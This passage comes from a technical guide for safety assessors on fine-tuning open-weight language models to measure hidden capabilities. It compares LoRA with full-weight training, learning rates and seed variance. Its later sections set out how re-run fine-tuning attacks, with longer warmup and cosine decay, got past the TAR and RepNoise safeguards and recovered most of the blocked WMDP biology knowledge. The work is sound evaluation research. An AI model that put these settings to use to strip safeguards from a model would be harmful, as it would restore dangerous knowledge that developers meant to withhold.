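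The team's figures allow a rough estimate of that capacity. Earlier research on synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per trained number, and memorising a typical training set takes at most about 1 bit per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on every layer contain about 2.7 million numbers for each unit of rank, so

capacity ≈ 5.5 million bits × r.

A rank-16 adapter could then hold about 88 million tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* attacks used 305 million tokens, which would require a rank of about 56 in a model of this size. Training on 20 billion tokens would require a rank of about 3,700, close to the maximum of 4,096 for a matrix of that width.

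This estimate may be too high, because a model can learn general skills without memorising every token. But it can also be too low, since it predicts that rank 16 would be enough for the 73 million tokens of programming questions in the table, and ranks 16 and 64 both fell short.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In the simplest case, each attempt at a problem gives the model one reward, or about 1 bit of information. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter has nearly 3 million parameters, and LoRA at rank 1 matched full-weight training in these experiments. An assessor who relies on reinforcement learning therefore has less reason to worry about rank.

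Having too few trainable parameters cannot fully explain LoRA's lower scores. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) compared the two methods on small image models, using the best learning rate found for each. This tuning narrowed the gap, but full-weight training stayed ahead even when LoRA had more trainable parameters. Most of the best runs reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the difference was in how well the models handled new images. It is unclear whether the same holds for language models.

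### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

In full-weight training, Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, η. In LoRA, it moves each entry of B by about η, and this change is multiplied by A before it reaches the weights. A's entries start out small, typically around 0.01 for a matrix 4096 wide. At rank 16 with α = 32, each weight therefore changes by 2 times a sum of 16 terms of about ±0.01η. The terms partly cancel, so the sum is usually around 0.04η and the weight moves by about 0.08η, less than a tenth as far as in full-weight training.

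Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full-weight training can leave LoRA barely trained. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compared the two methods at the same four rates on CLIP, a model that links images with text. At the lowest rate, 1e-6, LoRA reached a mean validation accuracy of only 19.13%. At rates high enough for LoRA to learn the task, it was competitive with full-weight training.

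Thinking Machines compared the best learning rates for LoRA and full-weight training across 14 Llama and Qwen models. LoRA's best rate was about 10 times that of full-weight training (9.8 when fitted). Anecdotal evidence suggested a ratio nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. The team attributes the higher ratio to LoRA's B matrix starting at zero. While B is small, changes to the A matrix have almost no effect, so LoRA learns slowly at first and short runs benefit from a higher rate.

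The team has no adequate theory for the ratio. One derivation predicts that it equals the model's width divided by 2α, which gives 64 for a width of 4096 and α = 32, far from the observed 10. The rough calculation above cannot explain the ratio either, because its result changes with rank, while the best LoRA learning rate in these experiments changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

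That stability depends on dividing by r. BA is a sum of r terms, one for each unit of rank, and each is expected to contribute the same amount on the first step. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so adding terms does not change its expected size. If the assessor instead sets α = 2r, the multiplier stays at 2 and the expected first change grows with rank. Going from rank 16 to rank 256 would make that change 16 times larger, and she would probably have to lower the learning rate.

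More recently, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a much larger ratio in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. The best learning rate was about 1e-3 for LoRA at every model size and near 3e-5 for full-weight training, a ratio of about 33.

Several differences could account for this. O'Neill and colleagues trained for one epoch (313 steps at a batch size of 16) with cosine decay, while Thinking Machines held the learning rate constant. Short runs and decay both tend to favour a higher peak learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues also tried LoRA rates spaced about a factor of three apart, and the loss changed little around the best one, so the figure of 33 is approximate.

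If a good full-weight learning rate is 3e-5, an assessor would try LoRA at 3e-4 under one ratio and 1e-3 under the other. She should test both, along with rates on either side, because too high a rate also hurts performance. O'Neill and colleagues found that at 3e-3, three times the best rate, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than before training in any of the 16 combinations of task and batch size.

Full-weight training can also look worse than it is because of its learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues first trained all the weights of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model at a learning rate of 1e-4, 2.6 times what their own rule recommended. After they lowered the rate to 4e-5, the loss came within 0.003 of LoRA's.

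With suitable learning rates, LoRA performed almost as well as full-weight training on these small datasets. Full-weight training had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full-weight training's improvement. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64 and hardly at all beyond that, although O'Neill and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each rank.

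Like Thinking Machines, O'Neill and colleagues compared the methods by loss, which can be a poor guide to test scores, as the experiments with repeated data showed. They checked whether lower loss meant better answers by having another AI model grade the answers from two of their models. For a given model, task and training method, runs with lower loss generally produced better answers, but the relationship did not hold across model families.

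### Choosing layers and batch size

Thinking Machines found that adapting only the attention matrices gave clearly worse results than adapting only the MLP matrices, even on small datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP adapters at rank 128, even though they had slightly more trained parameters (250 million versus 240 million). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results further. An assessor whose software adapts only attention matrices by default could get a low score that a higher rank would not fix.

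Large batches can hurt LoRA more than full-weight training. In an experiment with 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap between the methods widened as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines suspects that training a product of two matrices is harder than training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so an assessor can avoid most of the problem by keeping batches small.

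### How tuning shrank the claimed gains of LoRA variants

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA that supposedly perform better, so an assessor might wonder whether she needs one to find a model's full capability. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five change the starting values of A and B, three change the form of the correction, and one changes the optimizer.

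The original papers had reported large gains. PiSSA, which starts its adapters from the largest components of the original matrix, reported a gain of about 10% on a set of school mathematics problems. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of each change separately, reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning. LoFT, which adjusts the optimizer to imitate full-weight training, reported a further gain of 40.0% over DoRA.

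Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. A variant could therefore have scored higher simply because the chosen rate suited it better.

For their own comparison, Lee and colleagues tried learning rates over about three orders of magnitude, with four values in each. For some combinations of model and task, they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, plain LoRA and all nine variants peaked within 0.84 points of each other in mathematics. On three larger models, they compared fewer variants, and peak scores differed by 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B in mathematics, 0.43 and 1.75 for Llama-2-7B in mathematics and programming, and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B in mathematics.

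These experiments did not reproduce every original setup, so they do not prove that each claimed gain came from poor tuning. But the results for Gemma-3-1B show how easily that could happen. At rank 128 and a batch size of 64, its average mathematics scores were:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 6.3e-5 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 2e-4 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
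| 1.1e-3 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| 2e-3 | 13.3% | 9.6% |

At a learning rate of 2e-5, PiSSA scores 50% higher than plain LoRA, but at 1.1e-3 it scores more than four points lower. When each method uses its best learning rate, their scores differ by only 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference in best learning rates to the curvature of the loss, which limits the learning rate as in the earlier single-weight example. On Qwen3-0.6B, the loss curved about ten times more sharply at PiSSA's starting point than at plain LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

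The table also adds to the doubt about the LoRA attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a learning rate of 2e-5. At that rate, plain LoRA on Gemma-3-1B scored less than half its best score, though the length of the attacks may have made up for some of the difference.

Batch size mattered less than learning rate, as long as the two were adjusted together. Plain LoRA's best learning rate on Gemma-3-1B rose from 2e-4 at a batch size of 16 to 1.1e-3 at 128, while its best score stayed between 20.0% and 20.5%. The rate rose more than the square-root rule predicts, whereas O'Neill and colleagues saw almost no rise. An assessor with a limited budget can fix a small or medium batch size and use the trials to tune the learning rate, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

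The experiments did not include full-weight training, so the results cannot show whether LoRA reaches the same peak performance. They do suggest that trying more learning rates is a more promising way to raise a low score than trying a new LoRA variant.

### A matched search on prompt-safety classification

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared LoRA with full-weight training before and after tuning the hyperparameters. They trained two models of 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads a whole text and assigns a label, and the other was a decoder, which can also generate text. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

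The initial learning rates, 2e-4 for LoRA and 2e-5 for full-weight training, were based on the work of Biderman and colleagues. On the encoder, full-weight training scored 84.63% and LoRA scored 82.57%, a difference of 2.06 points. On the decoder, full-weight training scored 2.65 to 2.75 points higher than LoRA when the models learned only to give a label.

They then searched for the best rate for each method on the encoder, using six rates and the same number of runs for both. The validation scores were:

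| Rate, as a multiple of the starting choice | LoRA | Full-weight training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

Each method did best at a quarter of its starting rate, so their best rates still differed by a factor of 10. But the starting rates were a poor basis for comparison, because they lowered LoRA's score by more than three points and full-weight training's by almost nothing. When Alderete and colleagues repeated the test at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full-weight training 84.07%. The 90% interval for the difference ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, well inside the two-point equivalence margin they had set in advance.

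The way they scaled the adapters may explain part of LoRA's poor start. They divided α by the square root of the rank rather than by the rank, which with α = 64 and rank 16 gives a multiplier of 16. The learning rate came from Biderman and colleagues' setup, which used a multiplier of 2, so the same movement in A and B changed the weights only an eighth as much there.

On the decoder, Alderete and colleagues changed the rate only for LoRA. Halving it raised the score by 1.67 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 5.82. They did not run a matched search there, so nobody knows how much of the decoder's gap would remain after tuning.

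Alderete and colleagues had also reported that LoRA gained 4.00 points on the decoder when it learned to write a reason after each label. Halving the label-only model's learning rate reduced that gain to 2.33 points. They did not retune the model that wrote reasons, which might have improved as well.

These results come from small models on a single classification task, and a test of biology or cybersecurity knowledge could give different results. Still, the learning rate alone produced a difference of about two points between the methods, and a reader who saw only the original comparison would have attributed it to LoRA.

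### Memory and compute

Full-weight training needs far more memory than LoRA because the optimizer keeps extra numbers for every weight it trains. A common setup uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 gigabytes, and a rank-16 adapter with 44 million parameters adds 0.7 gigabytes. Both methods also need memory for intermediate results, which depends on the batch size and the length of the text.

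The saving in compute is smaller. For an N by N matrix, running the model takes N² multiplications per token, passing the error back to earlier layers takes another N², and computing the gradient of the matrix takes a third N². LoRA skips the last of these but adds 6Nr multiplications for its two small matrices. Its cost relative to full-weight training is

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N.

For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, a training step with a low-rank adapter takes about 67% of the compute of full-weight training at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. At rank 16, an assessor can therefore make about three low-rank runs with the compute needed for two full-weight runs. Low-rank runs can also often use cheaper hardware.

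LoRA uses less compute per token than full-weight training, but it can use more overall if it needs more data. In the programming experiment with raw text, LoRA at rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens to match the score that full-weight training reached with 4 billion. Each token took 79% as much compute, so LoRA used about four times as much in total.

### What an assessor risks by testing only one method

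With a dataset of a few thousand examples, an assessor probably loses little by using only LoRA, as long as she adapts the MLP matrices, uses a rank of around 64 and tunes the learning rate. If she can run a few more trials, testing other learning rates will probably help her more than trying a second method. But if she can make only one run, full-weight training may be safer, since its score on the safety-classification task changed much less with the learning rate. In reinforcement learning, though, Thinking Machines found that LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full-weight training did.

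If a model has built-in safeguards, there is reason to try both LoRA and full-weight training, even on a small dataset. LoRA has broken the TAR defence in a case where the matching full-weight run did not.

Testing only full-weight training is also risky, because full-weight training tends to damage a model's other abilities more than LoRA does. This damage can lower a proxy score, as can the damage from a high learning rate. In the study by Biderman and colleagues, models trained on programming questions averaged 41.4% on three tests of language understanding and reasoning after full-weight training, compared with 50.9% after LoRA at rank 64. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, though LoRA could forget more at high learning rates.

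An assessor with a large domain corpus could seriously underestimate the model if she uses only LoRA. Tuning the learning rate did not remove the gaps between LoRA and full-weight training on raw text, and the gaps grew with the amount of data. She also cannot assume that attackers would be limited to LoRA, because the protein-model experiments showed that full-weight training can be cheap. If she can run only one method in this case, she should use full-weight training.

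An assessor who cannot afford full-weight training can repeat the LoRA run at two or three ranks, tuning the learning rate for each. If the score is still rising at the highest rank, the adapters are probably too small, and full-weight training would probably score higher. If the score has levelled off, rank is less likely to be limiting it, but full-weight training might still do better. Either way, she should report that she tested only LoRA.

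## Random seeds and repeated runs

Repeating a fine-tuning run with the same data and hyperparameters but a different seed usually changes the score. An assessor who makes only one run can underestimate the model's capability because of an unlucky seed, while reporting the best score from several runs may overstate it.

### What a seed changes

The seed sets the order of the training examples, and so which ones share a batch. With LoRA, it also sets the random starting values of the A matrix. Some programs use dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each step to discourage memorising. The seed determines which values are switched off. Full-weight training starts from the released weights, so unless the assessor adds a new output layer, only the data order and dropout depend on the seed.

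Chance also affects the score when she tests the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program often draws one at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models on three mathematics tests, 20 times each, changing only the seed for this sampling. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 points. Two of the tests were so short that a single question was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

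An assessor should average over sampling seeds, because each evaluation is a noisy measurement of one model. Different training seeds produce different models, and an attacker can keep whichever is best.

Fixing the seed does not make a run exactly repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics chips split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that language models can give different outputs even when the seed is fixed, questions are run one at a time, and random sampling is turned off.

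Such differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing one bit of a network's starting weights led to a very different final model. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter model phi-1.5 three times with the same seed and six times with different seeds. The standard deviations were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.25 points respectively. An assessor should therefore save the weights of a good run, because rerunning the seed may not recreate them.

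### Early evidence from BERT

Much of the early research on seeds used BERT, a language model from 2018. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained its 340-million-parameter version 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the seeds. One seed set the data order and another set the starting values of a new output layer. The two seeds contributed about equally to the variation in results, although the new layer held only 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

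Dodge and colleagues' best run scored 77.3% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier papers had reported 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model. Dodge and colleagues picked the best of 625 runs by its score on 277 validation questions, so part of the gain is probably luck. Still, the best score kept rising even after hundreds of runs.

Some of the runs failed completely, scoring about the same as always giving the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced these failures to the first steps of training. The standard recipe left out Adam's bias correction, so the first updates were several times too large. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers then nearly vanished and the training loss hardly moved.

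Their own recipe restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of 3. They compared it with the standard recipe and with Mixout, an earlier method for stabilising training, using 25 seeds for each. On RTE, where always giving the most common answer scores 53%, the results were:

| Recipe | Average | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.9% | 4.5 | 67.5% |
| Mixout | 65.3% | 7.9 | 74.4% |
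| Mosbach and colleagues | 67.3% | 2.7 | 71.1% |

With the standard recipe, an assessor would most likely have seen a failed run, even though the same settings could reach 67.5%.

Failed fine-tuning runs, which researchers had often blamed on small datasets, can result from too few training steps. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and kept to three epochs, many more runs failed, but the failures almost disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full data. An assessor who sees many failed runs should therefore suspect the hyperparameters before the model.

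The table also shows that the recipe with the best average need not produce the best single run. Mixout's 3.3-point lead in the last column could be chance, since the validation set had only 278 questions. But a method with more variable results can be more useful to someone who keeps only the best run.

### Measurements on newer models

The effect of the seed varies widely between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.2 points, depending on the task. Results tended to vary more with smaller training sets, but the relationship was weak.

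Repeated runs of much larger models are rarer because they cost more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes before repeating one run with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than any difference they had been trying to explain. In the worst run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line required by the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so some of the lost points were probably due to formatting rather than reasoning.

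The standard deviation of those scores is 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to measure it well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. They also estimate that reliably detecting their largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe.

Other large models varied much less. Islam trained Qwen2.5-7B with three seeds on 170,000 commonsense reasoning examples, using a memory-saving form of LoRA, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Each score was an average over eight tests, which evens out some of the variation.

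Better hyperparameters can reduce the effect of the seed. Alderete and colleagues trained the encoder with 15 seeds in the prompt-safety comparison of LoRA and full-weight training. At the initial learning rates, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full-weight run. At the rates they chose after their search, every LoRA run scored within one point of the median full-weight run.

Rank may also affect how much results vary between seeds. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model to write database queries and found a standard deviation over three seeds of 6.3 points at rank 2 and 1.3 at rank 32. That model is far smaller than any an assessor is likely to test.

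When the training data is poor, the outcome of a run can depend largely on chance. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on a classification task with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong. Of three extra runs on the same data, one lost no accuracy, one lost 11% and one collapsed.

None of these experiments trained a model on a dangerous domain, and their results vary too much for an assessor to use a typical figure from them. She has to repeat some of her own runs with different seeds to learn how much the seed matters.

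### When scores spread smoothly

If an attacker makes several runs and keeps the best, the average score over seeds understates what he can expect. Let F(v) be the probability that one run scores v or less. The best of n independent runs scores v or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. When the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives

expected best of n = μ + c(n) × σ,

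where c(n) depends only on the number of runs. Suppose a model's true scores after fine-tuning have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and the risk threshold is 55%.

| Runs | c(n) | Expected best score | Chance that at least one run passes 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 53.4% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 54.7% | 43% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56.2% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 57.5% | 89% |

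The average stays near 50% however many runs the assessor makes. It is the right figure for a developer who wants to know what a training recipe usually achieves, or for an attacker who can afford only one run. But the protein-model training cost under 80 US dollars per run, and at that price an attacker seems to have little reason to stop at one.

An assessor can also estimate the expected best without assuming a bell curve. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggest using the scores of all the runs a researcher has already made to estimate the best of any smaller number. Suppose five runs scored 45%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 55%. There are ten ways to pick two of them. The higher score is 48% in one case, 50% in two, 52% in three and 55% in four, so the expected best of two is

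(48 + 2 × 50 + 3 × 52 + 4 × 55) / 10 = 52.4%.

The original formula in *Show Your Work* allows the same run to be picked twice, so its estimate is slightly lower, at 51.9%. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) discusses a later version that removes this bias.

*Show Your Work* recommends plotting the expected best score against the number of runs. If the curve is still climbing at the last run, an attacker who makes more runs will probably do better. The method cannot predict how much better, because it uses only scores the assessor has already seen.

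### When runs either work or fail

The bell-curve formula is misleading if some seeds work and others fail. Suppose a set of hyperparameters gives 65% for 30% of seeds and 26% for the rest. The average is about 38%, a score that no run produces. For 20 runs, the formula predicts a best score of 71%, although the highest possible score is 65%.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) produced this pattern in a small language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values, then trained the model on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU questions, the models split into two groups, one scoring near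 zero and the other scoring 25% (the score from guessing) or above. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all the models scored about 25% or better.

A model three times the size scored roughly at or above the guessing level in every run on the 10% mixture, so the failures may be rarer in the larger models that assessors usually test. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't start by erasing parts of the model. But an assessor who trained the small model only once on the 10% mixture might have concluded that it couldn't learn to take the test.

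For runs that work or fail, the useful figure is the chance of missing a success. If each run works with probability p, all n runs fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 30%, an assessor who makes five runs has about a one-in-six chance of never seeing the capability (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

| Share of seeds that work | Chance that five runs all fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
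|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

The assessor does not know p in advance. If she makes five runs and all fail, she can rule out only values of p above 45% (at the usual 95% confidence level). An attacker who uses the same settings but makes ten times as many runs might well succeed. For the same reason, researchers have re-run attacks on the safeguards TAR and RepNoise with five seeds each.

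Mosbach and colleagues' results suggest that better hyperparameters can also lower this risk by raising p, which may take less compute than repeating a poor configuration 29 times.

The assessor can also stop bad runs early. In their 2,100 BERT runs, Dodge and colleagues found that they could often recognise failing runs within the first epoch. On one dataset, with enough compute for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41, train them all for 30% of the full length and finish only the 11 most promising. Early scores are less reliable if a capability appears suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some abilities of small models trained from scratch appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training.

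An assessor should list the score of every run, since a mean and standard deviation can hide whether the scores were spread smoothly or a few runs failed. Even the full list may not show which happened. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their low score was an occasional failure, but they cannot be sure from three runs.

### Choosing the best run without inflating its score

If an assessor runs several models on the final test and reports the highest score, the result will tend to be too high. On m questions, a model with true accuracy p has a standard error of

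√(p(1 − p) / m).

With 200 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error of a model's score is about 3.5 points. If an evaluator trains five equally good models, their scores will differ slightly by chance, and the highest score will overstate that model's accuracy by about 1.16 × 3.5 = 4 points on average. With ten models the overestimate is more than 5 points, and it grows with more runs. If she reports only the highest score, she could say that a model had passed a threshold of 53% when none of her runs had produced a model better than 50%.

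The calculation assumes that the models make independent mistakes. Fine-tuned copies of one model often agree, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores by similar amounts. Suppose the five models give the same result on 160 of the 200 questions, and each has an independent 50% chance of answering each of the other 40 correctly. The standard deviation between their scores is then 1.6 points, and the best score is about 1.8 points too high.

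*Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect in an automated tool that tries many models on tables of data. The tool had reported the best test score among all the models it tried. The formula for independent mistakes predicted an average inflation of up to 1.30 points, but the measured average was 0.27, partly because the comparison was with a model already well chosen on validation data. Two thirds of the datasets showed no inflation, and the largest inflation was 3.25 points. The test sets were mostly large, with a median of 6,000 rows, and chance has a larger effect on scores from a benchmark of 200 questions.

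*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports sixteen training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, using four training set sizes and four seeds. The best run used the largest set and had an error of 0.035 on 1,000 test items, but three runs with the same data and new seeds averaged 0.041, no better than the runs on smaller sets. With the original seed, one increase in training data produced a statistically significant improvement, which disappeared with new seeds.

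The HALDETECT team retrained the model to find out whether more data helped, whereas an assessor wants to know how capable her best model is. A success that she cannot repeat with another seed still counts, because an attacker could also find a lucky seed. She should therefore test the same saved weights on new questions instead of retraining.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the run with the best validation score, running only that model on the final test, and reporting the test result. She should not report the validation score as the capability estimate, because it is inflated for the reasons above. Her choice did not depend on the test questions, so luck on them is as likely to lower the final score as to raise it. This stops being true if she uses the test score to make a decision, such as whether to try another seed, checkpoint or prompt, because she is then selecting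 on the test.

A small validation set has a cost, because she may pick the wrong run. If the true scores have standard deviation σ and the validation scores add independent noise with standard deviation s, the model she picks has an expected true score of

μ + c(n) × σ² / √(σ² + s²).

In the earlier example, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five runs has an expected true score of 54.7%. If an assessor picks the run that scores highest on 200 validation questions, its expected true score is 53.5%. With 1,000 validation questions, it is 54.3%. When questions are limited, moving some from the test set to the validation set helps her find the best run but makes its final score less precise. With 200 test questions, the 95% interval is already about seven points either way.

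## Evidence that weak settings hide capability

Five repeats of a fine-tuning attack were enough to overturn published results on TAR and RepNoise, two safeguards for open-weight models. The developers of each had attacked their own safeguard and reported that it held. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks with new seeds and small changes in settings, and recovered most of what the safeguards were meant to block. They used only kinds of attack that the developers had claimed their safeguards could resist, so the results differed because of how they ran the attacks.

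Safeguards are useful for studying under-tuning because researchers can use the unprotected model's score to estimate roughly how much capability there was to find. An assessor testing an ordinary new model has no comparable score to check their result against.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR is meant to keep a model's dangerous knowledge out of reach even after someone fine-tunes it. They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

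The first of its two stages pushes the model's internal representations of restricted text towards random vectors, while training on ordinary text preserves its other abilities. The second stage simulates attackers. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps and measures how uncertain the attacked copy is about restricted text. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be more uncertain. Over all rounds, it looks for weights θ that minimise

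λ₁ × average of R(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × K(θ).

R is low when the attacked copy cannot predict the next word in restricted text, and K is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between R and K.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly without TAR and 24.0% with it, about the same as guessing. They then ran up to 28 fine-tuning attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps, and the average score afterwards was only 31.3%. Models protected by four other methods of restricting knowledge scored between 57.2% and 60.1% after attack. The researchers concluded that attackers could not remove TAR even with thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

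### Repeating the attacks on TAR

Qi and colleagues ran three of the published full-weight attacks five times each with the developers' code, changing only the seed between runs. At the developers' request, they mainly tested a corrected version of the protected model, which scored 28.1% before any fine-tuning. They also repeated a LoRA attack from the original paper and designed a new full-weight attack. All five attacks in the table ran for 1,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 2e-5.

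| Attack | Developers' result | Re-runs with the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Full-weight, batch of 32, no warmup | no recovery | best of five above 60% |
| Full-weight, batch of 64, no warmup | about 45% | best of five above 60% |
| Full-weight, batch of 64, 30 warmup steps | no recovery | best of five above 60% |
| LoRA, batch of 64, no warmup | large recovery | large recovery |
| Full-weight, batch of 64, 100 warmup steps and cosine decay | not tested | large recovery, stable across seeds |

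The developers' three full-weight results all fell within the range of the re-runs, so they were genuine outcomes of those settings. They were just a poor guide to the best outcome. One way to express the difference is as a share of the hidden capability:

share recovered = (score after attack − score before) / (unprotected score − score before).

Qi and colleagues measured 71.1% for the unprotected model. A score of 45% therefore means that fine-tuning recovered about 39% of the hidden capability, and a score of 60% means that it recovered about 74%. The gap is too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, because the biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions and the 95% interval is less than three points either way.

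TAR's developers had meant to vary the order of the training data in their test attacks, but a fault in a standard software library replaced their seeds with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues explain in a later version of their paper that the attacks therefore used data orders that had already appeared in TAR's own training. As when test questions leak into a training set, the safeguard was tested on runs it had already been trained against.

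After fixing the fault, they tested the corrected model with 26 attacks on its biology safeguard, each 500 steps long and repeated with three seeds. The average score was 35.2%. They found that TAR held up consistently for 500 steps whatever the data order, but results varied between 500 and 1,000 steps. An assessor who used similar settings and stopped at 500 steps could have repeated her run several times, seen very little variation, and still missed the later recovery.

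### Large gradients at the start of training

To explain why the same settings worked with some seeds and failed with others, Qi and colleagues plotted the training loss for two of the published attacks. The loss spiked sharply in the first few steps, and the gradients were extremely large. The researchers suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which damaged the model before it could learn anything.

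TAR seems to leave the model at a point where a learning rate of 2e-5, which is normal for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, is too high for the first few steps. Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, but a large gradient means that the loss changes a lot over a short distance. If the slope also changes quickly, a step of ordinary size can overshoot, as in the single-weight example where the learning rate was above 2/h.

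An early spike can also slow down the rest of the run, because Adam divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of past squared gradients. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 100 for ten steps and a gradient of 1 from then on. With Adam's usual settings, √v is still about 12 after 500 steps, so the weight moves at about a twelfth of its normal speed. Qi and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but such a slowdown might help explain one attack whose loss curve TAR's developers plotted, in which the loss stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed high until the end.

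If abrupt early updates ruin the run, gentler ones should rescue it. Qi and colleagues therefore lengthened the warmup from 30 steps to 100 and added cosine decay. The loss then fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack recovered most of the model's biology score much more reliably. Adding up the learning rates gives the upper limit on how far a weight can move, in multiples of the peak rate:

| Schedule | First 10 steps | All 1,000 steps |
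|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 10 | 1,000 |
| 30 warmup steps, then constant | 1.8 | 986 |
| 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay | 0.55 | 501 |

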